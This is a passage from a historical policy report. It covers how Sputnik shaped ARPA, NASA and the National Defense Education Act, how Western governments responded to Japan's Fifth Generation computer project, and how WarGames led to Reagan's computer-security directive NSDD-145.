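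Politicians, journalists and the armed services certainly worked to make Sputnik a crisis. Johnson began planning his hearings on the night of the launch. According to NASA's history, he saw an issue that could help his career and his party as well as the country. *Life* ran an article arguing for panic. The Air Force announced a Directorate of Astronautics, which the Pentagon made it withdraw within a week, and Army experts complained publicly that the administration had overlooked their rocket. Killian's scientists had spent years asking for more basic research, and the president was now willing to listen.

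The Soviet rocket was real, however. Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile on 27 August, which many in the West dismissed as propaganda, and Sputnik showed that the claim was credible. Some insiders were honestly shaken. Herbert York, who became ARPA's first chief scientist, remembered consternation at every level of society and government.

The alarm was still much greater than the evidence justified. Killian told Eisenhower on 28 December that American progress on missiles was "impressive" and that the Soviets led largely because they had started earlier. The NASA historian Erik Conway goes further and argues in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* that the United States was ahead. The Soviets needed bigger rockets partly because their warheads were heavier.

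The claim is therefore about half right. The threat was real, but officials in Washington mostly created the crisis over it themselves. They judged public feeling by the newspapers, which were full of officials' warnings, an example of the positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones describe. Two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) was already reporting "near-hysteria" in the United States. Most people were only uneasy, but that was enough support for creating a space agency, because very few people were going to object to one.

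### ARPA after it lost space

Over the next two years, ARPA nearly became insignificant as its civilian space projects went to NASA and most of its military ones went back to the services. Van Atta estimates that about half the staff left. The budget fell to a low of $186 million. The Pentagon also gained a director of research and engineering with more authority than ARPA, and York left the agency to take the job. The services had often urged that ARPA be abolished.

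Other assignments, most of them linked to the White House or its scientists, saved ARPA. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists the agency's first three tasks as space, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, while Van Atta gives the third as nuclear test detection. According to the commissioned history, ARPA took on both rocket fuel and test detection under its first director, Roy Johnson, but he cared mainly about space and gave them little attention.

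Missile defence became ARPA's largest programme. Called Defender, it took 40 to 50% of the agency's budget between 1961 and 1966 and funded new kinds of radar and studies of how warheads behave as they re-enter the atmosphere. It was useful to presidents because the country was arguing over whether to build a missile shield, and ARPA could study the question but was not one of the military services that hoped to run the shield.

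The test-detection programme, Vela, was meant to make it harder to cheat unnoticed on a nuclear test ban, which the United States was negotiating with the Soviet Union. ARPA developed satellites to spot explosions in space and the atmosphere, and seismic instruments to pick up the shaking from underground tests. Talks on a complete ban failed, but the satellites supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited tests everywhere except underground. ARPA, founded because the Soviets were ahead, was helping to check an agreement with them within five years.

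ARPA took up computing in 1962, when it opened an office to study information processing, officially because it might help commanders control their forces. Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, had a much broader aim. He wanted people to work with computers directly and share them over networks. The office later built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. York later said that losing the space programme had left ARPA room for this and much else.

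ARPA's other programmes were later transferred or ended. The core of Defender passed to the Army in 1968, and research on counterinsurgency, which had grown with the Vietnam War, ended in the early 1970s. The agency's budget settled at around $200 million a year, and inflation steadily reduced its value. By 1972, when the agency gained more formal independence within the Pentagon and took its present name, DARPA, almost none of its original work remained.

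### NASA's share of the budget

NASA grew much faster and then shrank. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists how much Congress allowed NASA to commit each year, along with the figures for military space programmes.

| Fiscal year | NASA, $ million | Military space, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 490 |
| 1961 | 964 | 814 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 1,550 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 1,574 |
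| 1967 | 4,966 | 1,664 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 2,013 |

In 1959 the Pentagon still had more money for space than NASA. By 1965 NASA had more than three times as much as the Pentagon, so creating a civilian agency had moved most space funding out of the military.

Actual spending peaked a year after the approvals, in 1966. Distillations' *Sputnik Fever* (2014) puts it at $5.9 billion, or 4.4% of the federal budget. Cuts had begun before anyone landed on the Moon. The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, calculates that NASA has averaged 0.71% of federal spending since the 1970s and only 0.3 to 0.4% since the 2010s. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have given NASA its smallest budget since 1961, adjusted for inflation, but the cut did not go through.

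Sputnik led to the creation of NASA, which could attempt a Moon landing, but most of the growth in NASA's budget followed a later shock, under a later president. About 87% of the growth between 1959 and 1965 came after fiscal year 1961. President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. Popular demand does not explain his decision. *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* finds no sign that most people approved of the Moon programme, and attributes the programme mainly to the Cold War crises of the early 1960s.

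Other institutions created in 1957 and 1958 did not last as long. The President's Science Advisory Committee ended during the Nixon presidency, and the Senate merged its space committee into its commerce committee in 1977.

### Cause, size or timing

One view is that Sputnik only sped up the founding of ARPA and NASA, by cutting short a few years of argument. Much was already under way. An American satellite was months from launch, NACA wanted to work on space, and Congress had heard a proposal for something like ARPA in 1954. Once satellites were flying, somebody would have had to decide who ran them.

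Spending is the best evidence that Sputnik made these institutions bigger. According to the commissioned history, combined research spending by the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to over $13 billion in 1964. If the trend of the late 1950s had continued, it would have reached about $6 billion. But attributing the whole difference to Sputnik ignores other causes of growth after 1959. Congress gave NASA $5.1 billion for 1964 alone, so Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon accounts for a large part of the difference.

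The form ARPA and NASA took is the strongest evidence that Sputnik caused something new. For a decade, committees and boards had failed to give the defense secretary control over advanced research, because the services could resist each attempt. After Sputnik, a defense secretary in his first months in office, backed by the president, took space and missile defense away from the services. NASA's form was also new. NACA had researchers but little experience with large projects, the services had the rockets, and no earlier plan had combined the two under one civilian head.

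Sputnik therefore probably did little more than hasten the American move into space, but it did cause the creation of the particular institutions that ran the space programme. If Vanguard had reached orbit first, the Navy would have had the credit, and it would have been much harder to argue that the military should give up most of the programme. Sputnik explains less of NASA's size in the 1960s, and little of what ARPA became after 1960.

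## The National Defense Education Act of 1958

In September 1958, eleven months after Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to lend money to college students, equip school laboratories and pay for graduate study. Supporters of federal aid to education had spent more than a decade trying to pass something like it.

### Why earlier bills failed

States and local boards ran American schools, and after the Second World War they could not build classrooms or hire teachers fast enough for the baby boom. Davis (2011), in *The NDEA and American Education*, recalls teaching an English class of 45 in one of the richest districts in Texas, where one first-grade class had 65 pupils. Teachers' organisations wanted federal money for buildings and salaries. The Senate passed aid bills in three Congresses in a row, according to a Senate history that STS Infrastructures quotes, but all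 died in the House.

Stewart McClure was chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education. In the Senate Historical Office interview *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), he said that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce fought education bills with whichever of three issues suited the moment: "Reds, race, and religion".

The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and Southern members of Congress feared that federal money would bring orders to integrate. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, repeatedly offered an amendment to deny aid to segregated schools, and Southern members opposed bills that included it. The religious dispute was over whether Catholic schools should get a share of the money. The "Reds" objection was that federal aid was socialism and would let Washington control what local schools taught.

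The Chamber did tolerate federal money for a few specific purposes, such as vocational training and college for veterans. A bill with a narrow national purpose therefore had a better chance than one that helped schools in general.

### What was ready before Sputnik

Carl Elliott, a congressman from Alabama, had grown up on a poor tenant farm and arrived at university with $2.38. According to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, he went to Congress to create scholarships, but his education bills kept stalling over religion and race. Elliott did not support integration at the time either. His subcommittee was already holding education hearings around the country when Sputnik was launched, and an aide remembered him saying that they had better get home quickly.

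Elliott's ally in the Senate was Lister Hill, also from Alabama, who chaired McClure's committee. The two had already helped pass a smaller programme, a 1956 law supporting rural libraries. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Carl Elliott* traces that law to a bill Hill had proposed ten years earlier.

The Eisenhower administration was also worried about the supply of scientists. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (Johanningmeier, 2012) describes a committee of federal departments that began studying the supply in 1953 and two presidential committees that followed in 1956. One of these two had to recommend how to keep talented pupils in school and get them to college, which was also an aim of the 1958 act. Samuel Brownell, the federal commissioner of education, proposed a White House conference, held in 1955, to press states and towns to do more for their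 schools.

Part of the expected shortage came from the low birth rate of the 1930s and had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. One adviser calculated that the labour force would lose about 750,000 men aged 25 to 34 over the next decade. Several advisers concluded that employers would have to hire more women.

The idea that education was a form of defence predated Sputnik. *The First Line of Defense* (Ponte, 2016) traces it through both world wars and argues that the government made its first student loans during the second. By November 1956, *Parents' Magazine* was warning of a "coming international brains race", according to Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis*.

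### How the bill passed

Soon after the launch, McClure wrote a memo telling Hill that Sputnik was their opportunity, and made sure it was on top of the messages waiting for him when he returned from Europe. Hill called the staff in within ten minutes of reaching his office. They spent the next few weeks asking scientific societies, language teachers and federal agencies what they needed, and by January they had a bill. Elliott's staff worked with them by telephone, and the two groups drafted the core of the bill together in Montgomery, Alabama.

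The sponsors, their goal and many of the proposals were therefore ready before the shock, although the bill itself was not. Even so, the act is the clearest example so far of people using one of Kingdon's policy windows to pass something they already wanted.

The administration sent Congress a similar plan. McClure attributed the similarity to administration officials having talked to the same people. According to the House Committee on Education and Labor's report on the bill, *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), the House version contained all of the administration's corresponding proposals and added student loans and research on teaching with television and film.

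McClure said he had invented the "God-awful title", which he disliked because he thought education existed to develop the mind. But Ralph Yarborough, a senator from Texas, told Davis that he had suggested adding "National Defense" because nobody would oppose it. The sponsors also chose witnesses who would make the bill hard to attack. McClure recalled that if anyone mentioned socialism, the sponsors could point to the testimony of Edward Teller, the physicist known for the hydrogen bomb.

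The sponsors also wrote the bill to avoid the old objections. Section 102 barred federal officials from controlling any school's curriculum, administration or staff, which reassured defenders of local control and probably segregationists too. Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Defense Education Act Includes Loyalty Oath and Bar to Civil Rights* lists the lack of civil rights enforcement among the act's main faults. Private schools could borrow money for equipment but could not get the grants public schools received. When a Republican senator still raised the subject of church schools in committee, James Murray of Montana asked how he could live with himself for bringing it up at such a time, and the Republican dropped the subject.

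Another bill shows how much this design mattered. In 1958 the leaders of the National Education Association, the main teachers' organisation, backed a bill to provide general aid for salaries and school buildings. Congress considered it after the same shock, but it never reached the floor of either chamber. Sputnik helped pass aid for particular subjects and students, but not the general aid that schools had mostly been asking for.

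Elliott also had to give up the scholarships in his bill. The House committee had proposed about 23,000 a year, which opponents called wasteful and socialist. McClure thought Elliott had cleverly drawn all the opposition to this one proposal, so that nobody read the rest of the bill once the scholarships were removed. WHYY describes the change from scholarships to loans as his biggest compromise. Both may be right, but Elliott had gone to Congress to create scholarships, so he probably didn't plan from the start to lose them.

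### What the act paid for

The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958) authorised most of its programmes for four years, until June 1962. An authorisation is only a ceiling, because Congress must then appropriate the money separately. The main sums were:

| Programme | Authorised over four years, $ million |
|---|---|
| Student loans | 295 |
| Equipment and supervision for science, mathematics and language teaching | 300 |
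| Graduate fellowships | No fixed sum (up to 5,500 fellowships) |
| Testing, guidance and training for counsellors | 88 |
| Language centres and training for language teachers | 61 |
| Research on television, film and other teaching media | 18 |
| Training for technicians | 60 |

The fixed sums add up to $822 million. The act also offered up to $25 million in loans to colleges that could not afford their share of the student loan scheme. These loans and the fellowships bring the total close to the $900 million given in the Encyclopedia of Alabama. The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* puts the total at more than $1 billion. Congress increased the programme in 1959 and 1960, according to McClure's interviewer.

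Before the act, about half of the 1,746 colleges in an Office of Education survey reported having no student loan funds. Under the act, the government supplied up to 90% of a loan fund at each college, and the college supplied the rest. Students could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all. They had ten years to repay, starting a year after they left college, and paid 3% interest only from then. Borrowers who became public school teachers could have 10% of the loan cancelled for each year they taught, up to 50%. Colleges had to give special consideration to good students who wanted to teach or who were strong in science, mathematics, engineering or languages, but a student in any subject could borrow.

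**School equipment.** States received money for laboratories and other equipment under a formula that favoured poorer states. The formula multiplied each state's number of school-age children by a percentage. This was 100% minus half the ratio of the state's income per child to the national figure, and it had to fall between one third and two thirds. A state with 80% of the national income per child got a percentage of 60, and one with 120% got 40, so the poorer state received 1.5 times as much per child. But each state had to match the federal money, so a poor state could lose part of its share if it couldn't raise its half.

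The act allowed 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. A fellow received $2,000 in the first year, rising to $2,400 in the third, plus $400 for each dependant, and the fellow's university could receive up to $2,500 a year. Fellows could study any field, but only in a new or expanded programme, and people who wanted to teach in colleges had preference. The fellowships were meant to train more professors and to spread graduate education beyond the universities that already dominated it.

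**Testing and guidance.** States could test secondary pupils to find the most able and pay counsellors to steer them towards college. Universities also ran courses for counsellors, who received $75 a week while attending. Davis saw these programmes grow quickly but doubted they had much lasting effect, because principals then gave counsellors heavy loads of scheduling and routine advice.

The university centres taught languages that the country needed and that few Americans could study. Training for schoolteachers covered any modern language, but in practice it mainly strengthened Spanish and French, which high schools already taught. Davis never understood how this helped defend the country against the Soviet Union.

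### The loyalty oath

Anyone who received a loan or payment under the act had to swear allegiance to the United States. They also had to sign an affidavit that they did not believe in overthrowing the government by force or other illegal means, and did not belong to or support any organisation that did.

McClure blamed the requirement on office politics. The senior Republican on the committee was retiring, and a Republican staff member suggested a loyalty oath to him, hoping to impress his likely successor, Barry Goldwater. Goldwater fired the staff member anyway. Hill accepted the oath because he expected to get rid of it later, but the House liked it too.

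The defence label made such a clause easier to add but was not the only reason for it. Most states had already demanded anti-communist pledges from teachers in the early 1950s.

Professors objected that the affidavit treated them and their students as suspects. Several leading universities refused the money, and Harvard and Yale withdrew from the loan programme in 1959. That year John F. Kennedy, then a senator preparing to run for president, proposed repealing the affidavit requirement. Hill advised him to wait, but he insisted on an immediate committee vote without checking his support, and the full Senate sent the bill back to committee.

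McClure remembered the repeal as a triumph that helped Kennedy's presidential campaign. But according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, Congress first amended that part of the act on 16 October 1962, when Kennedy was already president. The amendment removed the affidavit but kept the oath of allegiance.

### Did the act produce more scientists?

The House committee expected the loan programme to help about 83,000 students in its first year and 125,000 in each of the next three, with an average loan of $600. It is much harder to tell how many new scientists the act produced. American universities awarded about 8,800 doctorates in 1958, 16,300 in 1965 and 29,500 in 1970, but college enrolment was also growing quickly, and the committee had already expected it to double by 1970.

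The same universities were receiving other federal money. In *Why America Needs Another "Sputnik Moment" to Tackle National Challenges*, Remington credits Eisenhower with quintupling the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research.

The original fellowships could account for at most about a fifth of the increase in annual doctorates between 1958 and 1965. This rough upper limit assumes that all 1,500 fellows in a yearly group completed a doctorate and that none would have done so without the fellowship. The real share must have been smaller, since some fellows dropped out and some would have found other funding, though the loans may have helped other students reach graduate school.

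The White House science office commissioned a study of the act nearly fifty years later. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005), in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, examined its funding for loans, school equipment, fellowships and guidance. They concluded that this funding had "contributed to general upward trends" and helped students from a wider range of incomes finish college. The second finding is easier to believe, because the loans went to students who needed the money, while the upward trends had several causes that the study did not separate.

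The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) followed the fellows' careers. But universities choose promising people for fellowships, so a fellow's later success does not prove that the fellowship caused it.

Davis goes further and suspects that proper research would show the act failed to draw a generation into science. He agrees with the historian Wayne Urban, whose book he was reviewing, that the act had little effect on science teaching in schools and did much more for higher education. The NSF paid for the new physics, biology and mathematics courses of the 1960s, which people often credit to the act. The physics project had begun in 1956, two years before the act passed.

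Personal accounts of the act's influence are mixed. Shirley Malcom, who attended a segregated Black school in Birmingham, Alabama, remembered supplies arriving in its empty laboratories, and she became an ecologist. William Davidow, later an executive at Intel, told an interviewer in Distillations that he chose science over business after Sputnik because he felt he owed it to his country. His account suggests that Sputnik could lead people into science without any help from the act.

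Around 1970 the shortage of scientists became a surplus, especially in physics. Universities need many new professors while enrolments are growing quickly, but far fewer once growth slows. For example, a university with 100 professors that loses three a year and expands its faculty by 7% must hire ten that year. If it stops growing, it needs only three, while graduate schools go on producing as many doctorates as before. Research funding was also tightening, and NASA's budget had been falling since the mid-1960s. Because a doctorate takes years, many of those looking for work in the slump had chosen their careers during the boom.

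### What survived

The government has not authorised the fellowships since the 1973 fiscal year, according to a note to the US Code on Justia. The programmes for equipment, testing and teaching media also ended or were replaced by later education laws.

The loan programme lasted much longer, although the administration had not included it in its 1958 proposals and the original act had told colleges to begin winding up their loan funds in 1966. Congress moved the programme into the Higher Education Act, the main federal law on colleges since 1965, and eventually renamed it the Perkins Loan programme. Colleges lost the authority to make new Perkins loans in 2017, 59 years after the programme began.

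The language centres also moved into the Higher Education Act, which Congress last renewed comprehensively in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Higher Education Act (HEA)* (2018). Ponte, who studied Uzbek with money from this programme during the war in Afghanistan, considers the centres one of the 1958 act's most lasting parts. Davis would instead choose the grants of up to $50,000 a year that helped each state collect better education statistics, because later federal school programmes depended on such data.

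The act also set a precedent. Eisenhower saw it as a temporary response to an emergency, but Johanningmeier argues that once schools had access to the federal treasury they never lost it. Opposition to federal aid continued, despite McClure's claim that the act ended it. Kennedy could not get his school bill through Congress, and large-scale aid to schools passed only in 1965, under Lyndon Johnson. By then the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had barred discrimination in federally funded programmes, which made Powell's amendment unnecessary. The 1965 law also tied its money to poor children, including those in church schools, so its supporters no longer needed to justify school aid as defence.

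## Western responses to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In October 1981, after three years of study, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its Fifth Generation computer project to an international audience. The project alarmed Western governments even though nobody had built the computers yet, whereas Sputnik was already in orbit when Washington reacted to it. By the end of 1984, American companies, the Pentagon, the British government and the European Community had all started large computing programmes, at least partly in response to the Japanese plan.

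### What Japan planned to build

In logic programming, which French and British researchers had invented, the programmer supplies facts and rules instead of the usual sequence of operations, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can conclude that Ann is Carol's grandmother. Each such step is called a logical inference.

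Practical problems may need enormous numbers of inferences, so MITI wanted machines in which many processors worked at once. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* gives the first target as a machine that made 30,000 inferences a second by December 1983. The eventual target was a billion a second. MITI hoped that such machines would store expert knowledge and let people use them by speaking or writing to them.

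The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in April 1982 to run the project, with 40 researchers on loan from industry. The project was meant to last about ten years. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

Gaines recalls that the plan shocked Western computer scientists because it came from an unexpected country and gave artificial intelligence a status it did not yet have in the West. People took it seriously because Japan had already done well in cars and semiconductors. Much of the press confused it with a separate eight-year project, funded by MITI, to build very fast machines for scientific calculation that would compete directly with American supercomputers.

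### Who spread the alarm and who doubted it

Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was among the first to raise the alarm. He thought the Japanese had modelled their plan on MIT's research and might be better at turning it into products. Roland and Shiman (2002) quote him in *Strategic Computing* as saying he "got on the horn and started screaming" to company presidents and Pentagon advisers.

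The warning that reached the public was a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, by Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, had helped to develop expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. The book argued that the country that introduced the new machines first could become the world's leading economic and strategic power. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* quoted its warning that the United States had a lead of two to three years but was "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". In Britain the computer maker Clive Sinclair called the book essential reading, according to Birss, in *Computers that think in Japanese?*

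Feigenbaum also testified to a House committee and suggested DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as one body that could organise a response. DARPA had long funded his research, and he had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, so he stood to gain if Congress believed his warning, whether or not it was right.

John McCarthy (1983), another leading AI researcher, reviewed the book and made a prediction that held up well. He thought building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed, but that common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He also mocked the "apocalyptic language" of people who wrote as if only one country's computer industry could survive.

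Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was harsher in The New York Review of Books. He noted that two American pioneers had claimed in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected Japan to produce some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and he saw little chance of a machine that could understand or judge in the usual sense of those words. In a later exchange of letters, Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied to his review of their book with jokes, and Weizenbaum complained that they had not answered his criticisms.

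Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. But Cooper kept citing the Japanese threat in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted.

Shocks based on announcements are especially hard to assess. Anyone with a suitable radio could pick up Sputnik's signal, but in 1983 there was no Fifth Generation machine to test. Legislators had to rely on experts, several of whom wanted money for similar research. A plan may also take a decade to fail, by which time the programmes created in response have spent their budgets.

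### Five responses

*Project START*, an article in a computing journal, lists three programmes as responses to Japan's challenge: an American industry consortium called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), Britain's Alvey Programme and Europe's ESPRIT. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative and a 1984 change to American antitrust law also belong on the list.

| Response | Start | Money | Legal basis |
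|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | January 1983 | About $300 million in its first eight years | Private consortium |
| Alvey Programme | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public | Budgets of existing departments |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | December 1983 | About $600 million planned for five years; about $1 billion spent by 1993 | Defence appropriations |
| ESPRIT | February 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half of it public | Decision of the Community's Council of Ministers |
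| National Cooperative Research Act | October 1984 | No research funding | Act of Congress |

**MCC** let competing companies share the cost of long-term research. Nineteen had joined by the time it opened in September 1983, and each paid for the programmes it wanted. The programmes covered computer-aided design, computer architecture, software and chip packaging. MCC held the patents, and for three years only the companies that had funded a programme could use its results.

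Companies that collaborate risk breaking antitrust law, and a firm that loses an American antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused. The National Cooperative Research Act cut this to the actual damage for joint research ventures that notified the government. It also required courts to weigh a venture's benefits to competition instead of treating the venture as automatically illegal. Roland and Shiman count more than 173 consortia that had registered by 1991.

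DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan for "machine intelligence" with three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA expected these applications to stimulate the underlying research. The vehicle, for example, would need computer vision, which would need faster parallel machines. No new agency was necessary because DARPA could run the programme itself. Congress provided the first $50 million in the defence appropriation that President Reagan signed on 8 December 1983.

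Alvey and ESPRIT each paid about half the cost of research that companies did jointly, often with universities. Alvey, named after the British Telecom engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it, covered chip design, software engineering, expert systems and how people interact with computers. ESPRIT required partners from more than one member state because the European Commission wanted national computer firms to work together.

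### What was already under way

The book appeared too late to have prompted most of these programmes. MCC's founders first met early in 1982, the Alvey committee reported that year, and Kahn wrote his first proposal for Strategic Computing in September 1982. Japan's announcement is a more plausible cause, but all five responses also had domestic origins.

Of the Western programmes, Strategic Computing had the most obvious causes other than Japan's project. Kahn had heard a similar idea from a colleague in the mid-1970s. He believed that years of tight budgets had left American computer scientists with more good ideas than money, and he happened to propose a new programme just as Japan was announcing its own. Cooper wanted to move university research into industry. The Reagan administration was also increasing defence spending quickly, so an expensive military programme had a good chance of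 approval even without Japan's project.

Japan's project provided an argument for the size of the budget. Kahn's first draft justified the spending by claiming that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should ask for substantially more than $50 million. Yet the summary of DARPA's published plan justifies the programme by military needs and recent technical advances, and does not mention Japan. DARPA could therefore justify the programme differently to Congress and the armed services.

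The case that Japan influenced MCC is stronger. William Norris, chairman of the computer company Control Data, called MCC's founding meeting partly in response to Dertouzos's warnings. But American companies also had a more immediate reason to cooperate, since Japanese firms had overtaken them in memory chips within about a decade. Forty companies founded a separate body in 1982 to pay for semiconductor research at universities. The Pentagon had begun a programme on faster military chips in 1979, two years before the Fifth Generation announcement.

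The antitrust law addressed a legal concern that had little to do with AI. Harvey Newquist, a historian of the AI industry whom Roland and Shiman cite, believed that IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC because the Justice Department had recently investigated them. The law made such ventures safer, but it did not make MCC possible, since MCC had opened a year before the law passed.

The European Commission had started talks with the largest European electronics companies before Japan announced its plan, mainly because American firms dominated their market. In Britain, the Fifth Generation announcement did lead directly to the Alvey committee, but computer scientists had their own reasons to welcome it, because British AI research had been short of money since the early 1970s.

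The Fifth Generation project therefore probably affected the timing and size of these programmes more than whether governments would support computing at all. The programmes' powers were also modest. Four could pay for research, and the other reduced a legal risk.

### How they ended

According to Tech Monitor, MITI gave ICOT about $240 million for its last phase, from 1989 to 1992, and offered foreign companies free access to the resulting patents. The goal was a machine with 1,000 processing nodes that could interpret human speech. The project closed in March 1993, after a final year of evaluation.

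As McCarthy had predicted, ICOT built the hardware but did not achieve machine intelligence. It produced several parallel inference machines, and the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's information processing society, calls the system the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. But few others were trying to build that kind of computer, and Japanese companies did not turn it into a successful product.

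Strategic Computing failed in a similar way. It did not produce general machine intelligence, and in the late 1980s DARPA moved the money towards very fast numerical computing for scientific problems. It made no formal announcement that it had dropped the original goal. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not ask DARPA to account for it. (DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and then withdrew its funding, partly because its computing director thought a favourable account would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.)

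MCC's board voted to dissolve it in 2000. Alvey finished in the late 1980s, and the British government declined to fund a successor on the scale its supporters wanted. ESPRIT went through several more phases before the European Union absorbed its work into a broader research programme in the late 1990s. Only the antitrust law, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, is still in force.

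### Did the exaggerated threat leave anything useful?

Kahn's comparison with Japanese spending turned out to be badly wrong. Strategic Computing alone cost about 2.4 times Ishikawa's total for the Fifth Generation project. The two budgets are not strictly comparable, because Strategic Computing also covered chips and military systems that ICOT did not work on. But they do not suggest that Japan was outspending the United States.

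Research funded because of a false alarm can still be good. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) gives the example of SAGE, an air defence system that was nearly obsolete when the US Air Force finished it in the late 1950s, because missiles had become a greater threat than bombers. But engineers working on it had developed computer memory and real-time computing that the whole industry later used.

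Strategic Computing made progress in speech recognition and parallel computing. Its self-driving vehicle never did what DARPA had promised, but Carnegie Mellon University's later vehicles were far better than anything that existed in 1983. Another project, DART, helped the military plan the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI, but they do not show the calculation.

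In 1984 MCC began Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as rules a computer could use. McCarthy had found nobody at ICOT working on the problem of common sense. A separate company later continued the work, but Cyc never gave computers general common sense.

Others argue that the Japanese threat drew people and money into the wrong work. In 1983 McCarthy thought the hope of quick applications was drawing too many students away from basic research. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist on a Pentagon advisory panel, feared that Strategic Computing would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve. He wanted the military to build on powerful microcomputers, which the commercial market was already improving. Cheap microprocessors later transformed computing, while ICOT's specialised machines failed commercially.

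The programmes also did little for the industries they were meant to protect. In 1990 Fujitsu, a Japanese participant in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker, which had taken part in Alvey.

The research was probably worthwhile, but the Japanese threat was a poor basis for choosing it. The lasting results were useful whatever Japan achieved. DARPA's money was new, not taken from existing computing budgets, though the people it attracted might otherwise have done other work. The antitrust law has lasted longest, partly because companies had reasons to share research costs even after ICOT closed.

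### Safety

None of the five responses gave anyone the task of making AI safe, which is unsurprising for programmes meant to catch up with or stay ahead of a rival. DARPA knew that autonomous weapons could be dangerous. It acknowledged in its plan that commanders worried about how such systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force can change quickly. It also expected defence against nuclear missiles to depend almost completely on automated systems. Its solution was to build machines that coped better with unexpected events.

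The main organised critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an online discussion among researchers at Xerox in October 1981. Its members objected to what they called "killer robots". Two of them, Severo Ornstein and the AI researcher Terry Winograd, argued that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. At a hearing about missile defence, two senators pressed Cooper on how a president could make an informed decision in the short time before an automated system had to fire. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical.

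Such critics mostly argued against building particular weapons, and Weizenbaum urged students to think about how their work would be used. Nobody seems to have drafted a plan for a public body that would test AI systems or limit their use. In 1983 most practical AI consisted of expert systems for narrow tasks, so people worried more about weapons that might contain AI than about AI itself. Kahn had a proposal to offer Congress when Japan announced its project, but a senator worried about autonomous weapons probably had nothing comparable to sponsor.

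## WarGames, the Morris worm and computer-security institutions

In June 1983, while Washington was debating how to respond to Japan's computer project, the film *WarGames* made President Reagan worry about computer security. Its teenage hero breaks into an American air-defence system, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. In November 1988, the Morris worm disrupted real computers. Both shocks exposed a vulnerability, and officials responded by trying to protect computers rather than build faster ones.

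### From Reagan's question to NSDD-145

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on its opening weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. On 8 June, the date MEL Magazine gives, he retold the plot to cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen the film. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey replied a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think."

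Both articles take the story from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. In a newspaper article, Kaplan (2016) adds that Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former NSA analyst. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret ones. Latham became the main author of National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, 15 months after asking his question.

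The directive also had an older origin, since it replaced a November 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. A White House staff member convened a small group to rewrite that policy, and the group first met on 29 August 1983, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The NSA supplied the first draft. In a covering note to the next draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a CIA official warned that adding computers had greatly widened the policy and that the NSA's role was controversial, but did not mention a film.

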